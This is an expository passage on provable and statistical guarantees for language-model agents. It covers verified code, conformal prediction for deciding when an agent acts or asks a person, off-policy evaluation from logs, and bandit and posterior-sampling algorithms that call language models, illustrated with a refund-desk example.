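When an agent writes software, it can be possible to prove things about that software. Such proofs have traditionally taken a lot of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Language models can now do part of this work. In systems that Dantas and colleagues describe, a model writes a program in the programming language Dafny, along with a contract and hints for the proof, and a verifier checks that the program meets the contract. One of these systems, DafnyPro, produced correct proofs in 86% of cases on a benchmark, 16 percentage points more than the best earlier system. This figure comes from a single study and is one of the seven claims that Dantas and colleagues rated "Very Low".

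People can accept a proof written by a language model without trusting the model, because the verifier rejects wrong proofs, however convincing they look. They still have to check that the proved statement is the one they need. For example, if a proof shows that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input of up to 1,000 characters, the program might still crash on a longer one.

These proofs cover the software an agent writes, not the actions it chooses. A refund agent could use a library that has been proved correct and still pay the wrong customer. The proofs may still help indirectly, because every design in this section relies on some ordinary software, such as CaMeL's interpreter or Agent-C's translation into logic, and easier proofs make it more practical to verify that software too.

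### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) to extend this kind of assurance to powerful AI systems in general. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. A shield has the same structure, with the abstraction as its world model, but Dalrymple and colleagues also want to cover harms in the physical world and bound the probability of those harms.

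Britain's research agency ARIA has funded such work through its Safeguarded AI programme. Language models have become better at writing proofs, as DafnyPro's result shows, but writing correct specifications remains a bottleneck. Dantas and colleagues conclude that no system yet gives formal safety guarantees for an agent's whole task.

The main objection is that nobody can make the world model and the specification accurate enough. For the world model, a short calculation shows how demanding the requirement is. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is at most p according to the model. Suppose also that at each step, the model's probabilities for what happens next are off by at most ε, measured as the share of probability that would have to move. Over H steps, the real probability of harm is then at most

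p + Hε

With p at one in a million, H = 20 and ε = 0.001, this is about 2%, nearly all of it from errors in the model. Reducing the second term to one in a million requires an ε of 0.00000005. Confirming by observation that an event missing from the model is that rare takes about 60 million trials without the event. The limits on testing extreme reliability therefore also apply to testing the model.

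A model without probabilities avoids this calculation by including every possible outcome. But the more outcomes it includes, the fewer actions the shield can permit. If the refund desk's model included the bank sending a payment to the wrong account, no refund would count as safe, and the shield would block them all.

The objection is much weaker for rules about a computer system's own records. The amount of a refund, the approval and the account number are entries in a database, and software can compare them exactly. A shop can get a proof that its agent never pays more than $500 without a recorded approval, provided every payment goes through the checked software. It can't get a similar proof that the agent never pays a fraudster, because the database doesn't record who is a fraudster.

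## Statistical certificates from held-out data

Software can check that a refund has a recorded approval, but it can't determine from the records whether a kettle arrived broken. For such judgements, a shop can set aside some past requests for which it has since learned the right decision. If it keeps these out of the model's training data and prompts, it can use them to limit how often the agent makes mistakes on new requests.

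### Split conformal prediction

Suppose the agent's model gives each possible action a confidence between 0 and 1, and the shop accepts an error rate of 10%. Split conformal prediction then takes four steps:

1. Collect 99 past requests, the calibration cases, and establish the right action for each.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and use the 90th as the threshold.
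4. For a new request, score every possible action in the same way and return all those that score no higher than the threshold.

The returned set contains the right action with probability at least 90%. In general, with n cases and an error rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If the 90th score is 0.7, an action passes when the model's confidence in it is at least 0.3:

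| Request | Pay | Refuse | Replace the item | Actions returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken kettle, with photo | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Pay |
| Parcel "never arrived" | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | Pay, refuse |
| Unclear message | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 | All three |

The proof relies on exchangeability, which here means that every ordering of the 99 old cases and the new one is equally probable. The score of the new request's right action is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. Without ties, the action passes if and only if that rank is 90 or lower, because then at most 89 calibration scores lie below its score, which therefore doesn't exceed the 90th. The probability of passing is therefore 90 in 100, and ties can only raise it.

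The guarantee holds however good or bad the model is, but a bad model makes the sets large. If the confidences were random numbers between 0 and 1, the threshold would be around 0.9, and each action, including the right one, would pass about 90% of the time. The set would then contain exactly one action for only about 3% of requests.

A stricter error rate requires more cases. An error rate of 1% requires at least 99, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the largest score. With the same 99 cases, an error rate of 0.1% would require the 100th score, which doesn't exist, so the method has to return every action. That rate requires at least 999 cases, about a third of the 2,995 failure-free runs needed to support a failure rate below 0.1%.

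The two figures mean different things because the conformal guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new requests. The true coverage varies from one set of 99 cases to another, around 90% with a standard deviation of three percentage points. A shop that calibrates once and then uses the threshold for a year might have a true coverage of 85%.

### Acting alone or asking a person

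If the returned set contains exactly one action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used this rule in a robot planner called KnowNo. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. If both options are in the set, the robot asks which bowl the person means.

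KnowNo has a language model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". It then asks the model to pick one by its letter and uses the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. This avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on sentence length.

Ren and colleagues also accounted for variation between calibration sets. They used 400 cases and chose the threshold so that the guarantee holds for 99% of possible calibration sets. Guaranteeing 90% in this way requires calibrating for about 93%. In simulations and on real robots, KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than the methods they compared it with. The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly and stops the robot if the right option is missing.

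The guarantee also counts tasks on which a person helped. Suppose an agent asks for help with 80 of 100 requests, always with the right action among its options, and handles the other 20 alone, getting 10 wrong. The right action was among the options for 90 of the 100 requests, which meets the 90% guarantee, yet half of the agent's independent decisions were wrong. In general, the error rate among these decisions can be as high as 10% divided by the share of requests the agent handles alone. A shop should therefore ask for this error rate as well as the overall rate.

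The rule also ignores what an error costs. If asking a person costs $5 and a wrong refund costs $100, asking pays off when the chance of error exceeds 5%. If a mistake costs $10,000, that threshold drops to 0.05%. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that opening the wrong file and emailing the wrong person may be equally likely mistakes, but only the first is easy to correct. They favor estimating how much an intervention would improve the outcome, though methods for this are not yet well established.

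### An average over easy and hard cases

Coverage of 90% is an average over all requests, so it can be much lower for some kinds of request. If 90 requests in 100 are easy and have 97% coverage, the 10 hard ones can have only 27% and the average is still 90%. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, describe this as a general weakness of using one threshold for all prompts, which gives hard prompts too little coverage and easy ones too much.

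Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each individual request. Without further assumptions, a finite number of calibration cases cannot achieve this exactly, because a new request is usually unlike any earlier one, and the calibration data then don't limit how badly the model might misjudge it.

To get a guarantee for each group of cases, a shop could calibrate separately for gift cards, damaged goods and missing parcels, but it would need to collect enough cases of each. Ye and colleagues instead let the threshold vary with chosen features of the prompt. Their guarantee covers any group that a weighted sum of these features can pick out. In a simulation with ten levels of difficulty and 10,000 calibration cases, a single threshold missed the 90% target on hard prompts, while their method stayed close to it at every level.

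The developer still has to choose the features, so a rare kind of request that nobody thought of remains unprotected.

### Why certificates for single steps don't add up

An agent that takes several steps creates another problem, because its early actions change its later inputs. Suppose the calibration cases come from clerks who always asked customers for a photo of the damage. The agent asks for "evidence" instead, and many customers send a long explanation without a photo. The agent's second-step inputs then differ from the clerks', so the agent's cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases.

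Even if each step had a valid certificate, the run as a whole might have none. For 20 steps with 95% coverage each, the union bound on the probability of at least one error is 20 × 5% = 100%. Errors at different steps can depend on each other in such a way that every run contains one.

In an example from Lin and colleagues, one coin toss decides both steps of a task. If heads makes both steps succeed and tails makes both fail, half of all runs succeed. If heads makes only step 1 succeed and tails makes only step 2 succeed, no run succeeds. Each step succeeds half the time in both cases, so a confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated at each step. No calculation that uses only these confidences can distinguish the two cases.

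Pooling all steps in one calibration set doesn't help either. In one of their experiments, an agent using Qwen2.5-32B understated its chance of success by 17 percentage points at step 1 and overstated it by 32 at step 6. Correcting its confidence with pooled data made its calibration look nearly perfect on average but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged.

### Calibrating on whole runs

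The solution is to treat each run as one case. Steps within a run can then depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable.

Ren and colleagues calibrate the multi-step version of KnowNo on whole runs that follow the right actions from start to finish. For each run, they take the model's lowest confidence in the right action at any step, and they compute the threshold from these lowest values. At every step of a new run, the robot forms a set of the actions that meet this threshold. If the right action meets it at the step where the model is least confident in that action, it also does so at every other step. With 90% coverage, the set therefore contains the right action at every step in at least 90% of runs.

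This also handles the effect of early actions on later inputs. As long as the robot has taken only right actions, its situation has the same distribution as in the calibration runs. This stops being true after a wrong action, but by then the run already counts as a failure under the guarantee.

Covering the whole run requires the agent to ask more often, because more actions pass at each step. If errors at the 20 steps were independent, 90% coverage for the run would require about 99.5% at each step. The shop also needs an expert to label the right action at every step of the calibration runs. The basic version allows only one right action per step, but Ren and colleagues extend the method to allow several.

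Lin and colleagues cite KnowNo as a method that certifies single steps, which understates what this version does, but they are right that the general problem remains open. Existing extensions of conformal prediction can correct for some changes in the inputs, adjust the error rate during use, or allow for limited departures from exchangeability. None of them directly covers an agent whose steps each depend on its full history. Like any other test result, the calibration is no longer valid when the model or the mix of requests changes.

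### Several attempts at a web task

Conformal methods can also certify a set of complete attempts. Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conf-Gen* on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks such as reserving a hotel or finding a research paper. They removed tasks that logins, advertisements or anti-bot measures made infeasible, and used 80% of the remaining 542 for calibration. GPT-4.1 attempted each task up to ten times and estimated after each attempt how much of the task it had completed.

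The agent keeps making attempts until one of these estimates exceeds a threshold. Calibration finds the lowest threshold at which enough of the calibration tasks have at least one successful attempt. A 65% guarantee with 434 calibration tasks requires success on at least 283 of them, slightly more than 65%, to allow for the one new task.

A single attempt succeeded nearly 60% of the time. Conf-Gen guaranteed success more than 65% of the time with fewer than two attempts on average, and nearly 80% of the time when it allowed more attempts. If ten attempts cannot reach the target, the method can only abstain, just as a conformal set can always fall back on including every action.

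The guarantee covers whether the set contains at least one success, but it doesn't identify which attempt succeeded. This resembles pass@k, while a refund agent needs something closer to pass^k. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues suggest running the attempts in a simulated environment and letting the user choose which plan to carry out. For a hotel booking, this could prevent a costly mistake if the simulation is accurate and the user recognizes the good plan.

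GPT-4.1 also judged whether each attempt had succeeded, so the theorem applies to the judge's verdicts. If the judge approves a set that contains no real success in 5% of cases, a 65% guarantee falls to 60% for real success. The judge and the agent are the same model, so they may well misinterpret some tasks in the same way. People could label the calibration attempts instead, since the method doesn't require an automatic judge.

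Another Conf-Gen experiment concerns when a chatbot should stop asking for clarification and answer an ambiguous question. Conf-Gen calibrates a threshold on a language model's estimate of how clear the question is, so that with a chosen probability the chatbot doesn't answer too early. On conversations from a public dataset, the method met its targets without always asking the maximum number of questions. It would suit a refund desk, where an extra question is a small inconvenience but a payment based on a misunderstanding may cost a lot.

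### A budget for wrong actions

A shop that prefers to limit wrong actions directly can use the method in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026). The shop sets a budget β, the largest acceptable probability that the system acts and is wrong. Three language models then discuss a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system either acts on the leading answer or continues. If it hasn't acted after the last round, it passes the question to a person.

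To decide, the system summarizes the discussion in two numbers: the average confidence in the leading answer and its lead over the runner-up. It looks up the 128, 256 or 512 calibration cases with the most similar numbers and calculates

share of these cases with a right answer − allowance for dissimilarity − allowance for chance

It acts if the result is at least 1 − α. The budget is β = δ + α + ε, where δ covers calibration failures, α covers the remaining risk of a wrong answer, and ε covers the information lost by reducing a discussion to two numbers.

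Wang and colleagues set δ to 3% and ε to 2%. With a budget of 15%, α is 10%, so the bound must reach 90%. With 512 cases, the allowance for chance is 7.6 percentage points, so at least 500 of them must have a right answer, even if the allowance for dissimilarity is zero.

Besides exchangeability, this guarantee requires that the allowance for dissimilarity be large enough and that ε cover the lost information. Diagnostic tests can expose a violation of these assumptions but can't prove that they hold. The extra assumptions allow a bound that is more specific than an average over all questions, though the bound is still the same for all discussions with the same two numbers.

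Across six benchmarks, the system handled up to 84% of questions by itself, with up to 96% accuracy on those. On the hardest benchmarks, it passed questions to people. Where it did act, wrong actions used 9–12% of the budget. Wang and colleagues had selected the budgets on training data so that wrong actions would use at most 10%, so the result mainly shows that this choice carried over to new questions, rather than that the system has a large safety margin.

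The budgets also have to be fairly large, because with these settings the system can't act at all on a budget below about 12.6%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the models' final answers are wrong only about 5% of the time, so any budget that lets the system act is looser than the error rate of accepting every answer. The method may still choose its actions well, but the certificate adds little for an agent that is already fairly accurate.

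### Bounds from old logs

The methods so far need calibration cases where the right action is known or where attempts have been judged. A shop that wants to replace its refund policy may instead have logs of the actions taken under the old policy and the rewards that followed. Off-policy evaluation uses such logs to estimate the total reward of a new policy before anyone runs it.

Suppose the old policy looked up the order for 30% of requests, paid 50% unchecked and refused 20% unchecked. The new one would look up 90%, pay 5% and refuse 5%. A logged request with a look-up then gets a weight of 0.9/0.3 = 3, an unchecked payment 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and an unchecked refusal 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. If both policies decide correctly after a look-up, the weighted average return is

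0.3 × 3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.95

which is exactly what the new policy would earn. The old one earned 0.68.

For a longer run, the weight is the product of the ratios at all steps. If the new policy is only 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each logged action, the weight after 100 steps is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. With a ratio of 0.9, it is about 0.00003. A few runs can therefore dominate the average.

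Confidence bounds are very loose when the estimates have a wide range. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, under which the error of an average over n runs is at most b√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability 1 − δ, where b is the range of the estimates. With b = 13,800 and δ = 0.05, reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about 35 billion logged runs.

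In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) obtain a much better lower bound by capping every weighted return at a fixed value. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average also holds for the true average. They use a twentieth of the data to choose the cap and the rest to compute the bound.

The test of the new method used 100,000 runs of a simulated car that has to climb a hill in 20 steps, with returns between 0 and 1. The largest possible weighted return was about 2.5 billion, but the largest in the data was only 316, and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000, which is uninformative because returns can't be negative. The new method gave a lower bound of 0.154.

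*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, presents a learning algorithm with a similar guarantee. The user sets a minimum performance, and the algorithm returns a policy below it with probability at most δ. A shop could use this to replace its old refund policy only when the logs provide enough evidence that the new one is at least as good.

Other methods try to avoid the exploding weights. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) derives its bounds from the value function, which requires assumptions about that function's form. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* notes that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so researchers use normal approximations. These approximations give narrower intervals, but without a strict guarantee for a finite number of runs.

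For a language-model agent, the weight depends heavily on what counts as an action. If each token is an action, a reply of 500 tokens with a ratio of 1.1 per token has a weight of about 5 × 10²⁰. But if the old and new agents write their messages with the same model and prompt, and differ only in how they choose between looking up, paying and refusing, the ratios for the message tokens are all 1. At most two ratios then remain for each refund request, and the bound can be useful. The shop has to log the probability of each decision when the agent makes it, because it may not be able to reconstruct the probability later.

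The old policy must also have tried the actions that the new one would take. If the old agent never looked up an order and the new agent always does, every logged request gets a weight of zero. The lower bound is still valid, but it can't be above zero, even though looking up the order is the best policy.

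## Classical algorithms that call a language model

Logs contain no information about actions that nobody has tried, so an agent sometimes has to try them. UCB and posterior sampling (PSRL) do this with limited regret, but they need numbers or tables as input. Language models can process text such as a customer's message, but they explore poorly. Several designs therefore let a classical algorithm control exploration and use language models for the steps that involve text.

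### Imitating an algorithm or carrying it out

Arumugam and Griffiths distinguish between a language model that imitates a learning algorithm and a learning algorithm that uses language models to carry out its steps. In the first design, the model reads the history and picks the action itself, so whether it explores depends on what happens inside the model. In the second, ordinary software runs the algorithm's loop and calls a model for one narrow task at a time, such as updating a belief. The loop produces the exploration, so the prompts don't need to include instructions to explore.

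*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach more generally. Its templates specify which models and tools an agent runs, in what order, and what each passes to the next. This makes an agent easier to understand, but a template specifies only how the parts connect, and a regret theorem also requires each part to compute the right thing.

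### PSRL with three language models

The PSRL agent of Arumugam and Griffiths replaces the probability distribution over possible worlds with a written summary of what the agent knows and how unsure it is. Each episode then has three steps:

1. One model reads the summary and writes down a plausible hypothesis about how the world works.
2. Another model chooses the actions that would be best if the hypothesis were true.
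3. After the episode, a third model updates the summary with what happened.

In the word game Wordle, for example, the player has six tries to guess a five-letter word and learns after each try which letters are right. The summary lists the clues so far, the hypothesis is a word that fits them, and the best action is to enter that word.

On the five-armed bandit with payout rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the temperature of the model that writes hypotheses mattered most. At temperatures up to 1, it often wrote hypotheses that favored the arm with the most successes so far, which made the agent nearly greedy. At 1.2, the agent had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling over 100 rounds. Arumugam and Griffiths ran it only 20 times and warn against concluding that the agent is better.

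In another test, the agent had 20 turns to solve a customer's technical problem by asking questions or suggesting solutions. GPT-4o wrote the initial list of possible causes, which sometimes left out the true one. With this list, the PSRL agent did about as well as the other designs. The PSRL agent did far better when the researchers made sure the list contained the true cause. A real shop couldn't guarantee this before it knew the cause.

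Arumugam and Griffiths shortened RiverSwim, the exploration test in which an agent swims against a current, to three states. Staying at the downstream end earns a reward of 0.005 per step and reaching the upstream end earns 1, but each attempt to swim upstream succeeds only 35% of the time. Performance depended heavily on the language model. With GPT-4o, regret grew almost linearly. The model misread probabilities in the hypothesis, planned badly, and occasionally dropped a transition from the summary. With o1-mini, regret was on par with classic PSRL. Reflexion, the agent that writes comments on its past episodes, stopped trying to swim upstream and collected the small reward.

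Adding a fourth state brought back linear regret, even with o1-mini. The model counted visits correctly, but its hypotheses repeatedly included transitions that don't exist, and the acting model often chose the small reward even when the hypothesis was accurate. Both models are old, and newer ones may handle longer rivers. But classic PSRL solves such small problems easily, so there is little reason to use a language model for them.

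The approach is more useful for tasks that lack the table classic PSRL needs. The agent had lower regret than the other language-model agents in Wordle and on a combination lock with 720 possible codes. Even with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, the best rival design did not significantly outperform the PSRL agent with GPT-4o in Wordle. The PSRL loop seems to provide a benefit that better reasoning alone did not.

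Some weaknesses come from posterior sampling itself. Suppose one of ten arms gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing, while an eleventh arm gives a small reward that reveals which arm is best. Posterior sampling never pulls the eleventh arm, because it only pulls arms that could be the best. It tries the ten arms one by one instead, and pulls 4.5 wrong arms on average before it finds the best one. Arumugam and Griffiths built an agent that weighs expected loss against information, and it pulled the revealing arm first in all ten runs.

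### What survives of PSRL's bound

PSRL's proof relies on the best possible return being equal, on average, in the sampled world and the true one. If the acting model's policy falls short of the best policy for the sampled world by at most ε, the expected regret rises by at most ε per episode, so the bound still holds with an extra term of εK after K episodes. Arumugam and Griffiths cite an existing result of this kind for imperfect planning, but they offer no proof for imperfect beliefs or imperfect sampling.

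We can estimate the effect of those errors too. Suppose that in every episode, the hypotheses come from a distribution that differs from the correct one by at most η, measured as the share of probability that would have to move, and that returns lie between 0 and 1. The average best return in the sampled world can then be off by η. The sampled world may also contradict the data with an extra probability of up to η, which costs at most another η. The regret is therefore at most

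PSRL's bound + (ε + 2η) K

With ε = η = 0.01, the extra term over 10,000 requests is 300. The agent's long-run average loss is therefore bounded but not guaranteed to shrink to zero. The same reasoning gives a tighter regret bound for a network that imitates Thompson sampling. A deviation of 0.01 per round adds at most 5 to the bound over 500 rounds, whereas comparing whole runs gave 1,250.

Nobody has measured η for a language model. It could be close to 1 if the summary omits an important transition, because nearly every hypothesis would then be wrong. A developer can remove some of the error by using ordinary code wherever possible. In RiverSwim, code could count the transitions, draw the probabilities and solve the Bellman equation exactly. In Wordle, it could pick a word at random from those that fit the clues.

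### RAFA: planning again after every action

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2023) presented RAFA in *Reason for Future, Act for Now* and described it as the first framework of this kind with a provable regret guarantee. At each step, a language model proposes several actions, predicts the state each would lead to, and repeats this from those states. Another call to the model scores the plans. The agent takes only the first action of the best plan, stores what happened, and plans again from the new state.

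RAFA did well in experiments with models that are now old. In Game of 24, where the player must use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers, RAFA with GPT-4 solved 93% of the puzzles. A method that searches for a solution without learning from feedback solved 81%, and Reflexion solved 21%. On 134 simulated household tasks, RAFA succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 93% for Reflexion.

The theorem covers a single run of T steps without resets. The regret, averaged over the prior, is of order

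[ (κ + 1) L √(I·T) + L·I + εT ] / (1 − γ)

Here L is the largest possible value, ε is the planning error, and I is how much the agent's uncertainty about the environment falls during the run. Knowledge from training lowers the bound by reducing I, but not by much. If a model starts with ten equally likely environments instead of 1,000, I falls by at most a factor of three, so the first term shrinks by at most a factor of 1.7. The whole bound grows like √T only if the planning error is of order 1/√T, or about 0.01 for 10,000 steps.

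The proof assumes that, for every possible history, the language model's predictions of the next state and reward equal those of Bayes' rule. Liu and colleagues call this assumption posterior alignment. For example, suppose an agent initially considers every share of valid requests equally likely, and 7 of the first 10 requests turn out to be valid. Bayes' rule gives the next request a probability of 8/12, or 67%, of being valid, so a model that predicts 70% violates the assumption. Martingale tests on older language models found systematic violations, and nobody has shown that current models satisfy the assumption. Liu and colleagues also discuss a weaker assumption about how the model was trained, but relying on it adds an error term to the bound.

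Basic RAFA doesn't explore deliberately, so its bound includes κ, which measures how well accurate predictions on the agent's own path carry over to the best policy's path. If the agent predicts its own path perfectly but is wrong about a better one, κ can be infinite. Two variants avoid κ, one by adding a bonus for informative actions and the other by sampling from the posterior. The sampling variant requires exact draws, which Liu and colleagues suggest approximating by giving the model a random resample of the agent's past experiences. This works with large amounts of data, but if the agent has tried an action once and it succeeded, every resample that includes the action shows a success.

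The theorem also doesn't describe the exact agent in the experiments. In theory, RAFA updates the history it uses for planning whenever its uncertainty has fallen by a set amount, but in the household tasks it did so after 20 failures in a row. Like some other bounds for runs without resets, this one compares the agent only with the best policy from its current state, so permanent damage the agent has already done may not count against it.

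### LEAD: handing control to a duelling bandit

In a duelling bandit, the agent picks two arms in each round and learns only which one won. A shop could compare two draft replies this way by asking a customer which is better. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Numeric Rewards*, measure regret in two ways. Suppose the best arm beats arm A 60% of the time and arm B 70% of the time, so A falls short by 0.1 and B by 0.2. A duel between A and B has a strong regret of 0.3, the sum of the shortfalls, and a weak regret of 0.1, the smaller of the two. A duel between the best arm and B has a weak regret of zero.

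GPT-4 Turbo soon included the best arm in most of its duels, so its weak regret was low. Its strong regret kept growing because it continued to compare the top few arms without settling on one. Strong regret stops growing only when the best arm is chosen for both sides of the duel, but GPT-4 Turbo wrongly treated a duel between an arm and itself as invalid, even when the prompt allowed it.

LEAD, designed by Xia and colleagues, combines a language model with the classical algorithm IF2. The model proposes two arms, and the winner of their match then faces every other remaining arm. If that arm loses, LEAD runs a round of IF2, which compares one arm with all the others and removes those that are clearly worse. The model then proposes again. Every match has a maximum length, so a bad proposal wastes only a limited number of duels.

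Whatever the model proposes, LEAD's expected strong regret is of order K log T / Δ, up to further logarithmic factors, where K is the number of arms and Δ is the gap between the best two. If the model's pairs always include the best arm after some point, the weak regret stops depending on T, apart from those factors. Xia and colleagues also show that LEAD has to check the model's proposals, because an algorithm that always follows them has linear regret if they never include the best arm.

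The proof therefore assumes nothing about the language model, but it does assume that the arms have a consistent order from best to worst, with stronger preferences between arms that are further apart. Customers might violate this by preferring an apology to a discount, a discount to a gift, and a gift to an apology. The developer must also supply the gap Δ in advance, although it is usually unknown. If the true gap is smaller than the value supplied, a match can end before there is enough data to identify the better arm.

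Xia and colleagues tested the guarantee by corrupting the prompt. In one test, they included a false history in which every other arm had beaten the best one ten times. In another, they instructed the model to minimize its reward. LEAD still converged to the best arm within 2,000 rounds, while the regret of GPT-4 Turbo alone kept growing. These tests used the cautious confidence setting from IF2. The settings that performed best with a normal prompt were much less cautious and limited each match to 50 duels. The theorem's formula gives a limit of at least 230 duels for five arms and 2,000 rounds, even with the largest possible gap.

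### Short lists

In a simpler design, the language model proposes a short list of actions once, and a bandit algorithm then chooses among them. This division suits language models because, in experiments, they have been better at suggesting candidates than at exploring.

Suppose a shop can respond to a late parcel with any of 10,000 combinations of discount, gift and wording. Over 10,000 rounds, each response earns between 0 and 1. The model proposes 20 combinations, and the best of these earns 0.03 less on average than the best of all. The regret has two parts:

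- Learning which proposal is best costs on the order of √(20 × 10,000), or about 450.
- Using the best proposal instead of the best combination costs 0.03 × 10,000 = 300.

The total is about 750. For a search over all 10,000 combinations, the figure is √(10,000 × 10,000) = 10,000, the most any agent could lose. This makes sense because 10,000 rounds are only enough to try each combination once.

These figures leave out constants and logarithms. Including those from UCB1's proof raises the loss from learning from 450 to about 3,800, still well below 10,000. The advantage is temporary, because the 0.03 is lost in every round. By the simple formulas, the bound for searching all the combinations becomes the smaller of the two after about ten million rounds.

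The regret theorem guarantees only the first part. It does not limit how much worse the best proposal is than the best combination, and the bandit can't measure this gap because it samples only from the list. Testing even one excluded combination for an advantage of 0.03 takes on the order of 1/0.03², or 1,100, rounds. Such omissions occurred in the customer-service test, where GPT-4o sometimes left out the true cause.

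One could ask the model for a new list after every 1,000 rounds. But if the bandit restarts each time, its total regret from learning over ten lists is 10 × √(20 × 1,000), or about 1,400. New lists are then worthwhile only if they reduce the average gap by at least about 0.1, which is impossible when the gap is only 0.03.

Many papers combine language models with bandits. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026), in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, found more than 300 candidate papers and selected over 100. A bandit algorithm's regret guarantee applies to such a system only if the system's rewards behave as the theorem assumes and its list of arms either stays fixed or changes only in ways the proof allows.

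### Choosing among models

The options in a bandit can also be language models. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that sends each prompt to one of K models. A person or a stronger model can score the answers at most m times in T rounds. The system describes each prompt with d numbers and estimates how each model's score depends on them. It then picks the model whose estimated score plus a bonus for uncertainty is highest.

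After every T/m prompts the model answers, where T is the total number of prompts and m is the number of scores available, the system requests a score for one of the model's past answers. With 10,000 prompts and 500 scores, that is one score for every 20 answers. The system chooses the answer whose score would most reduce its uncertainty, which may not be the latest.

The regret is of order dT√(K/m), up to logarithmic factors, and drops to order dT/√m if every review covers the answers of all K models. Wei and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor 1/√m in the second case, so halving the worst-case regret takes four times as many reviews.

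They tested the method on Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 judged the answers of different models. The table shows results for six models, 60,000 prompts and d = 40, when each review covers a single answer. The last column leaves out constants and logarithms:

| Reviews | Regret | Regret if the system reviews only the latest answer | dT√(K/m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,583 | 3,790 | 186,000 |
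| 5,000 | 2,296 | 3,021 | 83,000 |
| 20,000 | 1,568 | 2,091 | 42,000 |

The theory assumes that no choice loses more than 1 per round, so the regret can't exceed 60,000. The formula's value is below 60,000 only in the last row, where it is still more than 25 times the measured regret. Choosing which answers to review helped in these tests, but it made little difference when each review covered all six models.

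The proof assumes that each model's average score is a weighted sum of the d numbers, with fixed weights. Wei and colleagues consider this realistic because reward models often work in a similar way. The assumption fails if a provider updates one of the models during the run.

Even if all the assumptions hold, regret only compares the system with the best of the K models for each prompt. If every model wrongly refunds a certain kind of gift-card purchase, choosing any of them causes no regret. Different models do tend to fail on the same questions. The system also learns from the judge's scores, so it may come to prefer a model that the judge overrates.

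Adding a better option raises the standard against which a bandit algorithm is compared. Suppose a person handles every request correctly at a cost of 0.05 each, for a net reward of 0.95 per request. If a bandit algorithm chooses between this person and a language model for 10,000 requests, it loses on the order of √(2 × 10,000), or about 140, compared with always using the better of the two. Its average reward is therefore at least about 0.94, however bad the model is. The model may still make some serious mistakes while the algorithm learns which option is better.

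A fixed classical policy, such as "look up the order, then follow the shop's rules", can play the same role as the person. A learning algorithm such as UCB is harder to include because it improves as it handles requests, so its average reward changes during the run. If it gets few requests early on, the system may reject it before it has learned anything.
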